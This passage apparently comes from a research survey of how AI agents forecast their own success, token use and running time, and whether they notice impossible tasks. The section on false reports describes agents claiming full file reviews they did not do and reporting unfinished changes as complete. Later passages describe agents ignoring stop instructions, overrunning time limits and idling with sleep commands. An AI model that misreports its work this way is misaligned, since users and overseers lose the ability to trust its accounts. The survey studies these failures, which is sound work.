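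On research tasks, agents' confidence predicted success much better at the end of a run than halfway through. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents using five open models (Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6) search the web to answer hard questions and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC across models and question sets was 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. Confidence was still much too high at both points. It averaged 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

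Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to *path switching*, giving up one line of search for another. An agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador might first search for ambassadors, find nothing, and then search for schools attended by Nobel laureates. Its confidence during the first search is a poor guide to whether the second will succeed. Confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome before the last switch (below 0.15), but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it.

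Stopping a research run because the agent sounds doubtful is risky. Predicting failure whenever confidence was below 80% at the halfway point would have been right 68% of the time, only slightly better than predicting failure for every run, since 62% of all runs failed. At the end of the run, the same rule was right 95% of the time but caught only 46% of the failures. In a test with two of the models, restarting after a doubtful final answer worked better than interrupting the agent to make it reconsider.

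Early forecasts were more useful on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Halfway through a run, the AUROC was 0.66 for Qwen3.5-27B, 0.72 for GLM-4.7 and 0.78 for Qwen3.5-122B. Agents also switched paths less often on these tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to commands changing files, which makes early mistakes harder to leave behind than an unsuccessful search. If they are right, mid-run forecasts should be more reliable when an agent's actions are hard to undo, but three models on one benchmark are limited evidence.

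### Forecasts for terminal tasks

Suvarna and colleagues also used command-line tasks but asked for the forecast before the agent started. They compared a large open model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones that can run on a personal computer, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is the Qwen model with further training on terminal tasks. They measured success over 32 attempts per task, which gives a more reliable rate than a single run. The forecasts in the table are approximate, calculated from the success rates and gaps.

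| Model | Benchmark | Forecast | Actual success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 80% | 42% | 38 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77% | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63% | 22% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, but not by enough, so the gaps grew by two or three points.

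GLM-5.2's gap is smaller partly because it succeeds more often. A model that succeeds 73% of the time can overestimate its success rate by at most 27 points, while one that succeeds 42% of the time can overestimate by up to 58. On TBLite, the gaps for GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B were about half the maximum possible, and Qwen3.5-9B's was about two-thirds. Tmax-9B's training also seems to have narrowed its gap mainly by raising its success rate, which was 13 points higher on TBLite than the original Qwen model's. Its average forecast was only about 3 points lower.

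On TBLite, none of these forecasts beat a baseline that predicts the model's average success rate for every task. GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21 against the baseline's 0.20, Tmax-9B had 0.30 against 0.25, and Qwen3.5-9B had 0.40 against 0.24. The baseline requires knowing the average success rate, but a user could estimate it from a modest number of trial runs.

The small model, Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated its success by very different amounts on two tasks. On a task about registering a machine-learning model, it predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts. On a task about a web connection with login tokens, it predicted 88% and never succeeded. GLM-5.2 also predicted 88% for that task and solved it in 26 of 32 attempts (81%). Both models had only the task text, so they may have judged how hard the task looked without accounting for their own abilities.

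### Newer models and finished work

There is less evidence on probability forecasts by the strongest 2026 models. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents predicted their own scores on long, specialised tasks and were overconfident on average. Agents with more information were better calibrated.

Newer models can still be poor at judging whether code is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models to accept or reject finished implementations without telling them who had written the code. The models were right 53% of the time. Claude Fable 5 accepted 92.9% of the incorrect implementations, and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0%.

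A stricter reviewer would not necessarily do better. Suppose a model accepts only 40% of incorrect implementations, but also only 42% of correct ones. For yes-or-no verdicts, AUROC depends only on the difference between these acceptance rates:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + 0.42 - 0.40}{2} = 0.51.$$

That is almost exactly chance. This model would catch most of the faulty work, but only because it rejects most work of any kind.

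Agents often judge their work by tests they wrote themselves, which can share the code's mistakes. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages. In results pooled across several agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, work that passed the agent's own final test passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. The rate was 24.5% when the previous stage had failed. An agent that treated passing its own test as near-proof of success would be badly overconfident, especially when building on unchecked earlier work.

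Models do better when they compare several complete attempts. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model the logs of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task and had it score them. Choosing an attempt at random would have been correct 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 85%. Qwen3.5-9B's highest-scored attempt was correct 54% of the time, Tmax-9B's 55%, and GLM-5.2's 65%. The logs included commands and their output, which may reveal failures that a patch alone does not.

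An agent's output can also reveal more about its chances of success than its stated confidence does. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) found that an agent's stated confidence predicted failures on software tasks with an AUROC of 0.57, while a small separate model, trained to imitate the agent, reached 0.77 using only the text the agent produced. The agents tested included one built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The small model's raw scores were not calibrated probabilities, so they too would need rescaling before being read as chances of success.

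### Wrong forecasts and false reports

A wrong forecast is different from a false report of what the agent did. Suppose an agent reads all 40 files in a project, reports that it read them all, and says there is a 90% chance that it found every fault. If it missed one, the forecast may have been too high, but the report is still true. If it had read only 30 files and reported reading 40, the report would be false even if the other ten contained no faults.

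*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured such false reports with a test called OverclaimBench. The test gave agents sets of files to review and used the record of tool calls to check which ones they had opened. A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Across twelve models, 67.9% of the 1,140 runs left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

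Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted faults, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the five review tasks to require thorough reading, so the rates may be lower in everyday use.

When an agent wrongly reports success, it can be hard to tell whether the agent believed its own report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to put a drop-down menu on a web page. The agent changed one form, confirmed that the program compiled, and reported that all the changes were in place. Other controls on the same page still used plain text boxes. The agent may have known it hadn't checked them, or it may have believed that changing one form was enough.

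Inaccurate reports of completed work and overconfident forecasts need different remedies. Comparing a report with the record of tool calls can reveal that an agent never opened a file, but not whether a sincere 90% forecast is too high. Testing that requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes. Rescaling can then correct the forecasts, but a corrected probability is still misleading if it rests on checks the agent never made.

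## How well agents predict time, tokens and other costs

When a plan has a deadline or a budget, an agent has to predict how much time, how many tokens and what other resources the work will take, as well as whether it can do the work. Agents are poor at predicting resource use. In most tests, they underestimate how many tokens they will use but overestimate how many minutes they will take.

### Re-estimating the budget at every turn

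Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can update a cost estimate during a task, as a project manager does at each milestone. The test has two stages:

1. An agent attempts a task with no budget enforced. The researchers record every turn, its cost and the final outcome.
2. They replay the record to the same model up to each turn except the last. They tell the model the budget and how much it has used so far, and ask how much more it needs. The model gives a range, such as 900 to 1,100 tokens, or answers "impossible" if it no longer expects to succeed within the budget.

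Asking afterwards keeps the tokens spent on forecasting out of the cost of the task.

The researchers tested five models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B) in four environments. In Sokoban, a puzzle, the models push boxes onto targets. In Search-R1 they look up facts to answer questions, and in SWE-bench they repair software. These three environments had token budgets. The fourth, Warehouse, simulates an electronics distributor and has separate limits on money, weeks and storage space.

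If a successful run needs $R$ more tokens and the model gives the range from $L$ to $H$, the score is

$$S = \begin{cases} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \dfrac{H-L}{R}\right) & \text{if } L \le R \le H, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the run needs 1,000 more tokens. A range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8, and 600 to 1,400 scores 0.2. A range of 700 to 950 scores zero because it doesn't include 1,000, and 0 to 2,000 scores zero because it is too wide. Answering "impossible" also scores zero.

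This score favours narrow ranges over reliable ones. Suppose the remaining cost is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 1,500 tokens. Giving that whole range would always capture the true cost but score only 0.09 on average. The highest-scoring range, about 960 to 1,500, averages 0.30 but contains the true cost only 54% of the time. The researchers also didn't ask for ranges with a particular chance of containing the true cost, so a low hit rate doesn't prove bad judgement.

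In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the ranges were too low more often than too high. Asking for a single number at the start gave the same result in Sokoban and Search-R1. The Claude models were the least biased, and Gemini and Qwen the most. The budget may have contributed to this bias. A model that gives a range is predicting that the run will finish within budget, so if the run goes over, the range will probably be too low.

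Models that solved more tasks were not reliably better forecasters. In Search-R1, Opus had a higher success rate than Sonnet (75.8% against 71.1%), but Sonnet's predicted ranges contained the actual value more often (36.5% against 23.1%). In Warehouse, the agents usually predicted storage use better than a formula that assumed each turn would match the average so far, but the formula was often just as good at predicting money spent.

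### Stopping when the agent answers "impossible"

After using 60% of the budget on runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even these late warnings could save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because of *false aborts*, which stop attempts that would have succeeded. The table shows the range of savings across the five models and their combined false alarms.

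| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms during successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0% to 19% | 2 of 1,677 answers |
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% | 15 of 2,843 answers |
| SWE-bench | 7% to 51% | 0 of 2,560 answers |
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 545 of 6,399 answers |

Warehouse accounts for 97% of the false alarms and also has the largest savings. Its runs don't naturally pass or fail, so the researchers matched recorded runs with cash targets and budgets, and made half of these combinations unreachable. The overall figures therefore depend heavily on an artificial definition of failure.

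The software repairs are a more realistic test. Stopping early would have caused no false aborts there, but it would have caught only 44 of 125 failed runs. The rest were *false continues*, attempts that continued even though they were going to fail.

A live agent could raise a false alarm at any turn, so the share of would-be successful runs it abandons might be higher than the share of false alarms. If each turn had an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, the agent would abandon 26% of ten-turn runs that would have succeeded. False alarms probably cluster in the same runs, which would make the loss smaller. The calculation used recorded runs, so it doesn't show how well the rule would work in live use.

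### Training a model to estimate its budget

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simpler Sokoban puzzles. They began with supervised fine-tuning on 794 examples with correct answers. On a test with equal numbers of possible and impossible cases, the accuracy of the model's feasibility judgements rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Random guessing would get 50%, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the required format.

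Predicting the remaining cost was harder. The untrained model's ranges contained the true cost 10.5% of the time. One version reached 47% after fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate, narrow ranges. The midpoint of its range was typically 28% away from the true cost.

Versions of the model trained to give ranges up to 2,000 tokens wide did better than that 47%, with ranges that contained the true cost about 90% to 97% of the time. But the whole budget was 2,500 tokens, so such wide ranges are of little use. The reward also favored narrow ranges in the same way as the score, so it gave the model little incentive to reach 90%.

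Reinforcement learning was also unreliable. When the model wasn't fine-tuned first, it learned to answer "impossible" every time, which earned a small reward in half the cases. Reinforcement learning on a different fine-tuned version reduced the hit rate from 53% to 13%.

The skill transferred poorly between tasks. Three models trained on either Sokoban or Search-R1 kept only 17% to 36% of their average reward when tested on the other. Direct training on software repairs didn't work well either. The trained model judged feasibility correctly only 28.9% of the time, and almost half its answers were in the wrong format. Reliable budget estimates would therefore probably require training data from the same kind of work, and even that might not be enough.

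### Token forecasts before the start

Before starting a task, agents also underestimate how many tokens they will use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict their token use for 500 software repairs. The agents could explore the code and run commands first, but not attempt the repair. All eight models usually guessed too low, and the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the repair.

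The underestimates were largest for input tokens, the text the model reads. Because each prompt contains the whole conversation so far, the model reads the early parts many times. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the total input over $n$ turns is

$$2{,}000 \times \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

This comes to 110,000 tokens for 10 turns and 420,000 for 20, so doubling the number of turns almost quadruples the input. An agent that counted only the new text would predict 40,000 tokens for the 20-turn run, less than a tenth of the true figure. But repeated reading can't explain the underestimates in *BAGEN*, because Lin and colleagues counted only the new tokens in each turn.

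No forecaster could predict every run's token use exactly, because it varies between runs of the same task. When Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on the same repair, the highest token count was about twice the lowest on average, and 30 times the lowest in extreme cases. Human estimates of difficulty were only a rough guide to token use. Of the repairs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair in the "over an hour" group.

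*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' forecasts with those of a small statistical program trained on records of earlier runs. Before a run started, the two were about equally accurate. On software repairs with GPT-5.4, the agent's average error was 152,000 tokens and the program's was 144,000. Once the work was under way, the program predicted the remaining token use more accurately, with an average error of 80,000 tokens compared with the agent's 126,000.

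This study also asked for ranges that should contain the true cost 90% of the time. The agents' ranges contained it only 52.7% of the time before the start and 77.0% during the run, which is clearer evidence of overconfidence than the hit rates in *BAGEN*. The program's ranges contained it 82.0% and 91.2% of the time, respectively.

The program needs relevant records. On an unfamiliar type of task, its error during the run was 47% larger than the agents' own, but after learning from 20 tasks of that type, its error was 15% smaller. Using its forecasts to decide when to stop recorded runs took 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while letting the same share of runs reach their end, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure how many of those runs had solved the task.

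### Forecasts in minutes and seconds

Models tend to make the opposite error when asked about running time, guessing too high. Garikaparthi asked four models how long they would take on 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text, then timed them. The average estimate was 7.0 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 4.4 times for GPT-4o. The two small open models usually guessed too low, with a median estimate of 0.55 times the actual duration for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B.

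The models did not seem to account for how much they would reason. GPT-5's median overestimate fell from 7.8 times at minimal reasoning effort to 3.8 times at high effort, mainly because its answers took longer. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, it produced three to five times as much text, but its estimates didn't increase in proportion. Its median estimate fell further, to 0.59 times the actual duration.

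GPT-5 may have been estimating how long a task would take from how hard it looked. Garikaparthi gave it 11 pairs of tasks in which the harder-looking one finished sooner, and it correctly identified the slower task in only two. This evidence is fairly weak, because the tasks in four of the pairs finished less than a second apart and the other three models scored close to chance.

In a separate test of six multi-step tasks with tools, GPT-5 finished each task in 41 to 75 seconds but had expected to take 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o spent about ten minutes on each of four tasks and had underestimated the time for three of them. The same model can therefore overestimate quick runs and underestimate slow ones.

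In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found a similar pattern in longer programming tasks. Agents had to rebuild programs from a working copy and its documentation, without seeing the source code. Before starting, each agent had to estimate how many minutes the task would take.

| Agent | Average forecast | Average running time | Ratio | Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
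| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 99 min | 85 min | 1.16 | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 72 min | 17.5 min | 4.12 | 1% |

Opus looks much better calibrated than GPT-5.5 largely because both agents guessed roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, and Opus happened to work for about that long. On runs shorter than 25 minutes, Opus overestimated by as much as GPT-5.5 did on the same tasks.

To measure how far forecasts vary with the task, the researchers fitted the line

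$$\log \hat{T} = \alpha + \beta \log T,$$

where $\hat{T}$ is the forecast and $T$ the actual running time. A slope $\beta$ of 1 means that forecasts grow in proportion to running time, and a slope of 0 means that they don't change at all. The slopes were 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. With a slope of 0.24, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast only 1.7 times as long.

More information didn't make either model's forecasts consistently more accurate in a follow-up with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models received the task text alone, the text with documentation, or both with a sandbox where they could try things out. Sol's forecasts, which were already too long, grew longer with more information.

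### *AgentTime*'s wider range of tasks

In the main *AgentTime* experiment, most forecasts overestimated how long tasks would take. The experiment used 18 benchmarks, with tasks ranging from single exam questions to research projects lasting many hours.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median running time | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
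| Average overestimate | 3× | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| Typical miss in either direction | 3.8× | 2.9× | 2.6× |
| Slope | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average overestimate but not in the typical miss. If an agent forecasts 20 minutes for one ten-minute task and 5 minutes for another, its average overestimate is 1× but its typical miss is 2×. Fable's average overestimate was close to 1×, but its typical miss was 2.6×.

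The slopes were close to 1, unlike in the preliminary study. This may be because the tasks were more varied. Ranking an exam question and a research project by duration is easier than ranking two programs by how long they take to rebuild. The newer models could also explain the difference, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

Working for a set time is a different skill from forecasting. In another experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents to work for a full specified period, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock. Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, Sol 39% and Fable 4%. Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18, compared with 2.9 for its forecasts.

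Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked 1.9 times as long and Astra 12.1 times. Fable also exceeded the shortest requested time for each task 79% of the time. In one test in Codex, it had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question but thought for ten minutes before checking the clock, and answered after 15 minutes. An agent may therefore overrun a time limit even when the prompt states it.

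Some agents that finished on time had spent part of the run idle. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command. Each of the three agents scored higher with the longest requested time than with the shortest on only about a quarter of tasks.

After a run, agents could estimate its length well if they could see timestamps. Sol's estimates were then typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and other time cues, they were typically off by a factor of 5.38, mostly because of short exam questions. The agents seem to read the time from their records, so a deployed agent would probably benefit from a clock and a log of how long earlier steps took.

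### Why tokens come out too low and minutes too high

An agent can underestimate how many tokens it will write and still overestimate how long it will take, if it also underestimates its speed. Suppose it expects to write 20,000 tokens at 30 tokens per second, which would take about 11 minutes. It actually writes 40,000 tokens at 80 per second and finishes in 8 minutes 20 seconds. Its token forecast is half the true figure, but its time forecast is a third too long. None of these studies asked the same agents to forecast both tokens and time on the same runs, so whether this happens in practice is untested.

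The experiments do test some of the other possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agents underestimate tokens but not other costs | The underestimates in *BAGEN* extend to Warehouse, where the costs are money, simulated weeks and storage | Too simple |
| Forecasts made during a run are lower than those made before it | Both Bai and colleagues and Lin and colleagues found token estimates too low before the start | Can't explain the direction by itself |
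| Agents forget that they reread earlier text | This affects total input but not the new tokens counted in *BAGEN* | Could explain only part of the underestimates |
| Agents judge their own speed by human speed | Changing whose time the question asks about changes the forecast | Partly supported |

In another preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for a human were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Rewording the question without changing whose time it asked about changed the estimates by about 10% or less.

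The agents were therefore not just repeating human durations. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast version of the programming language Lua, Fable predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human. On short tasks, however, neither model predicted that it would be faster than a human. The study found the largest overestimates on short tasks, as would be expected if agents allow for their own speed only on long projects.

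This still doesn't show where the estimates come from. Agents may have learned typical durations from human writing, timestamps in their training data, or both. They may also assume the wrong generation speed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that their experiments can't separate these possibilities.

### When a long forecast is not a safety margin

An agent that overestimates its running time can still have too little margin for delays when the work runs long. If its forecast hardly varies with the task, the margin is largest on quick tasks, where the agent needs it least, and shrinks as tasks take longer.

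Opus 4.8 in the program-rebuilding study is a good example. Its runs took between 10 and 177 minutes. If its fitted line passed through the average forecast and running time, the forecasts would be

$$\hat{T} = 99 \times \left(\frac{T}{85}\right)^{0.24}.$$

That gives 59 minutes for the ten-minute run and 118 minutes for the 177-minute run. With a 30-minute deadline, the agent would turn down the short task, although it could finish with 20 minutes to spare. With a two-hour deadline, it would accept the long task and finish almost an hour late. Its average forecast was 16% too long, but that would not have prevented it from missing the two-hour deadline.

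Forecasts that grow in proportion to the task come closer to providing a real safety margin, but deadlines based on them still have to allow for scatter in the errors. If a user had set each deadline in *AgentTime* equal to the agent's forecast, about 83% of Sol's runs and 63% of Fable's would have finished in time. Assuming the errors are log-normally distributed, deadlines would have to be a little over twice Sol's forecasts and about five times Fable's for 95% of runs to finish in time. Fable needs the larger multiplier because its forecasts are less inflated but almost as scattered. These figures come from runs under ordinary conditions, so deadlines would have to be longer still with a slower server or a live environment that changes while the agent thinks.

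An agent that overestimates how long a task will take may still be overconfident in other ways. In the preliminary study, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated both their running times and their final test scores, the scores by about 20 percentage points. Spare time also doesn't make up for a shortage of another resource. For example, an agent that expects to need an hour and 200,000 tokens, but actually needs half an hour and 400,000 tokens, will exhaust a 300,000-token budget with plenty of time left.

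## Whether agents recognise plans that cannot work

Sometimes the right feasibility estimate is zero. If the agent preparing the sales report has no access to the figures and no way to get it, the task has no solution. If the request arrives at 16:55 and the work takes at least eight minutes, the task has a solution, but the agent can't meet the 17:00 deadline. And if the agent downloads last month's figures by mistake, the client gets the wrong report even if every step succeeds.

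To recognise that a plan cannot work, an agent has to know what its tools can do, how much time is left, and how each step affects the final result. Most tests of this ability record whether the agent stopped, but not how likely it thought the plan was to succeed.

### Tasks with no solution

The clearest evidence comes from puzzles that a program can prove unsolvable. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* includes ten of these among its 50 tasks. The researchers made them by altering solvable tasks, for example by removing the only truck in a delivery's destination city. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) received each task in plain English and either wrote a complete plan or acted one step at a time through tools. In both settings, the prompt explained how to declare a task unsolvable.

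The models did so in 32 of 360 episodes on unsolvable tasks (8.9%) and in 1 of 1,440 episodes on solvable ones. An "unsolvable" verdict was therefore almost always right, but the models gave it so rarely that their verdicts had little discrimination. If going ahead counts as a forecast of success, the AUROC is

$$\frac{1 + 0.999 - 0.911}{2} = 0.54.$$

Most of the detections with complete plans came from one task, in which no robot gripper could pick up a ball. The models detected the problem in 13 of 24 attempts at that task and in 9 of 216 attempts (4%) at the other nine tasks.

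The step-by-step results are harder to interpret because any action that broke the rules ended the episode, and about nine in ten of the missed cases ended that way. An agent that would have given up after a few failed attempts could not show that. But agents could have inspected the situation before acting, and they rarely did.

These are old models that don't reason at length before answering. The same work cites a result in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, identified 27% of unsolvable block-stacking puzzles as unsolvable. Planning ability has improved a lot since then, as the title of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) suggests. That paper's comparison mainly counts the tasks a model finds a valid plan for, so it doesn't show whether better planners also recognise when no plan exists.

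### Missing tools

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested newer models on tasks that had become impossible because a tool was missing. They built the tasks in three steps:

1. They ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on solvable tasks, each with a fixed set of tools.
2. They identified the tools that all the successful runs had used.
3. They removed those tools.

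This produced 1,036 tasks. Human reviewers checked 283 of them and agreed that 94.7% were impossible with the remaining tools.

The prompt told agents to assess feasibility first and to reply "STOP" if a required tool was missing. The *false continue rate* is the share of impossible tasks on which an agent carried on. Averaged over four sets of tasks, it ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved the most original tasks (59.6%) but still carried on with 54.6% of the impossible ones. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, four of the nine models carried on more than 90% of the time.

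Depending on the model, runs that continued until they failed used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as runs that stopped. GPT-5.5 used about 6,000 tokens when it continued and 1,300 when it stopped. But the tasks on which it stopped may have been simpler, so stopping every time might save fewer tokens than this ratio implies.

Some of the false continues were probably not misjudgements. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 cases by hand and found that the agent had usually answered without calling any of the required tools. The prompt forbade this, but a model that knows the answer may be right that it can help the user. The largest Qwen model sometimes suggested outside services the user could try, which counted as continuing even though it implies that the model had noticed the gap. The researchers also report how many impossible tasks each model "correctly completed", but these counts exactly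 match the numbers of false continues, so they can't show how many answers were correct.

Splitting the work between two models led to far fewer false continues. A planner listed what the task required, and an executor then called the tools.

| Model | False continues when working alone | False continues as planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6% to 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8% to 19.6% |
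| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6% to 4.1% |

The two models that did worst alone became the best planners when paired. This suggests they could recognise a missing tool but often failed to check for one. But the researchers ran the pairs only on impossible tasks, where a planner that always replied "STOP" would get a perfect score. They did not measure how often the pairs wrongly aborted solvable tasks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from greater reluctance to start.

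### Contradictions and missing information

Agents notice some obstacles more easily than others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, turned 100 solvable tasks into 400 unsolvable ones in four ways:

- *Contradiction.* They added constraints that ruled out the usual methods.
- *Missing information.* They rewrote the request so that it depended on private information the agent couldn't get.
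- *Missing tool.* They removed an essential tool and required the agent to use it.
- *Missing image.* They removed a picture that the task depended on.

The table shows how often five of the twelve models refused.

| Model | Contradiction | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
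| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 61% | 10% | 2% | 44% |

All twelve models refused 60% to 80% of the contradictory tasks, but refusal rates for tasks with missing tools ranged from 2% to 75%. A model can find a contradiction by reading the text, but to notice a missing tool it has to work out what the plan needs and compare that with what is available. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3 Pro refused less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in three of the four categories, although some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

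In another part of the benchmark, where a tool broke but a working substitute was available, no model refused more than 2% of the time. As in the formal puzzles, the models often continued with tasks they could not complete but rarely gave up on ones they could.

### Deadlines that have passed or are out of reach

A best-case estimate can't show that a plan will finish on time, but it can show that the plan won't. If the time is now $t$, the deadline is $D$ and the remaining work takes at least $R_{\min}$, the plan is certain to be late when

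$$t + R_{\min} > D.$$

An agent that starts the eight-minute sales report at 16:53 can't finish before 17:01, so it should say so at once. A 16:50 start passes this check, but the report was still late. The check works only if $R_{\min}$ is a true minimum, and the forecasts that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected were usually too long to serve as one.

Marín (2025), in *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, tested the simpler skill of recognising that a deadline has already passed. One of the eight scenarios describes a chemical spill that requires a response within 20 minutes of an alert. The alert was 25 minutes ago, and the model has to say whether the response can still meet the deadline. The deadline had passed in four scenarios but not in the other four.

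Three small models answered every question correctly when the wording was conversational. Two others, Jamba-1.5 and RWKV-6, reportedly said yes every time, even when it was too late to act. Marín lists their accuracy as 0%, but yes was the correct answer for the four deadlines that were still open, so at least one of these results must be wrong.

The three successful models did worse when Marín rephrased the questions and required a strict yes or no. Phi-3-mini's score fell from 100% to 75%, Qwen2.5-7B's to 62.5% and a small DeepSeek-R1 model's to 37.5%. Marín concludes that the models had matched familiar phrases instead of comparing times. But the rules for extracting answers from their text also became stricter, so formatting may explain some of the drop. There were only eight scenarios, so Phi-3-mini's 25-point drop amounts to two answers.

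The study is mainly of historical interest, because its models have at most 8 billion parameters and comparing 25 minutes with 20 should be trivial for a 2026 frontier model that reads the question carefully. A deployed agent has a harder task, since it must notice the time without a question to prompt it. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) comes closer to testing this by having pairs of agents negotiate a job offer against a running clock, but it studies how they adapt their strategy, not whether they can tell that a deadline cannot be met.

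### Schedules that become impossible along the way

An agent can also make a feasible task impossible through its own choices. *Haste Makes Waste* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Recipe2Plan, a set of 65 pairs of recipes. The agent has to finish both recipes in a pair as quickly as possible. It can chop vegetables while water boils, but some steps have to follow others within a few minutes.

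GPT-4o completed 90.8% of the pairs without these time limits between steps and 21.5% with them. A simple scheduling program completed every pair under both conditions, so all the tasks were feasible at the start. In one failed run, GPT-4o tried to save time by heating oil before preparing the ingredients to go in it, and the oil stayed on the heat too long. This first step had already put the plan at risk, although nothing had visibly gone wrong yet.

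When the researchers listed all the constraints in the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate rose only to 27.7%, so misunderstanding the recipes was not the main problem. The rate rose to 49.2% when they also told the model to ignore speed and focus on completing the recipes. GPT-4o could therefore avoid many of these failures when it was not also trying to be fast. Wu and colleagues chose pairs in which rushing was likely to break a time limit, so the drop would probably be smaller for ordinary recipes. On the other hand, every action in the simulation worked and took exactly as long as planned. With execution noise, even a valid schedule could miss its time limits.

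*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in a simulated kitchen. GPT-4o completed 47% of tasks in which every action took effect immediately and 11% of those in which cooking or filling a pot took time. An attempt failed if it used more than 1.5 times the minimum number of steps. GPT-4o often correctly started the slow jobs early but then wasted steps, for instance by waiting while food cooked. The tasks with delays were also longer on average, so waiting doesn't explain the whole gap.

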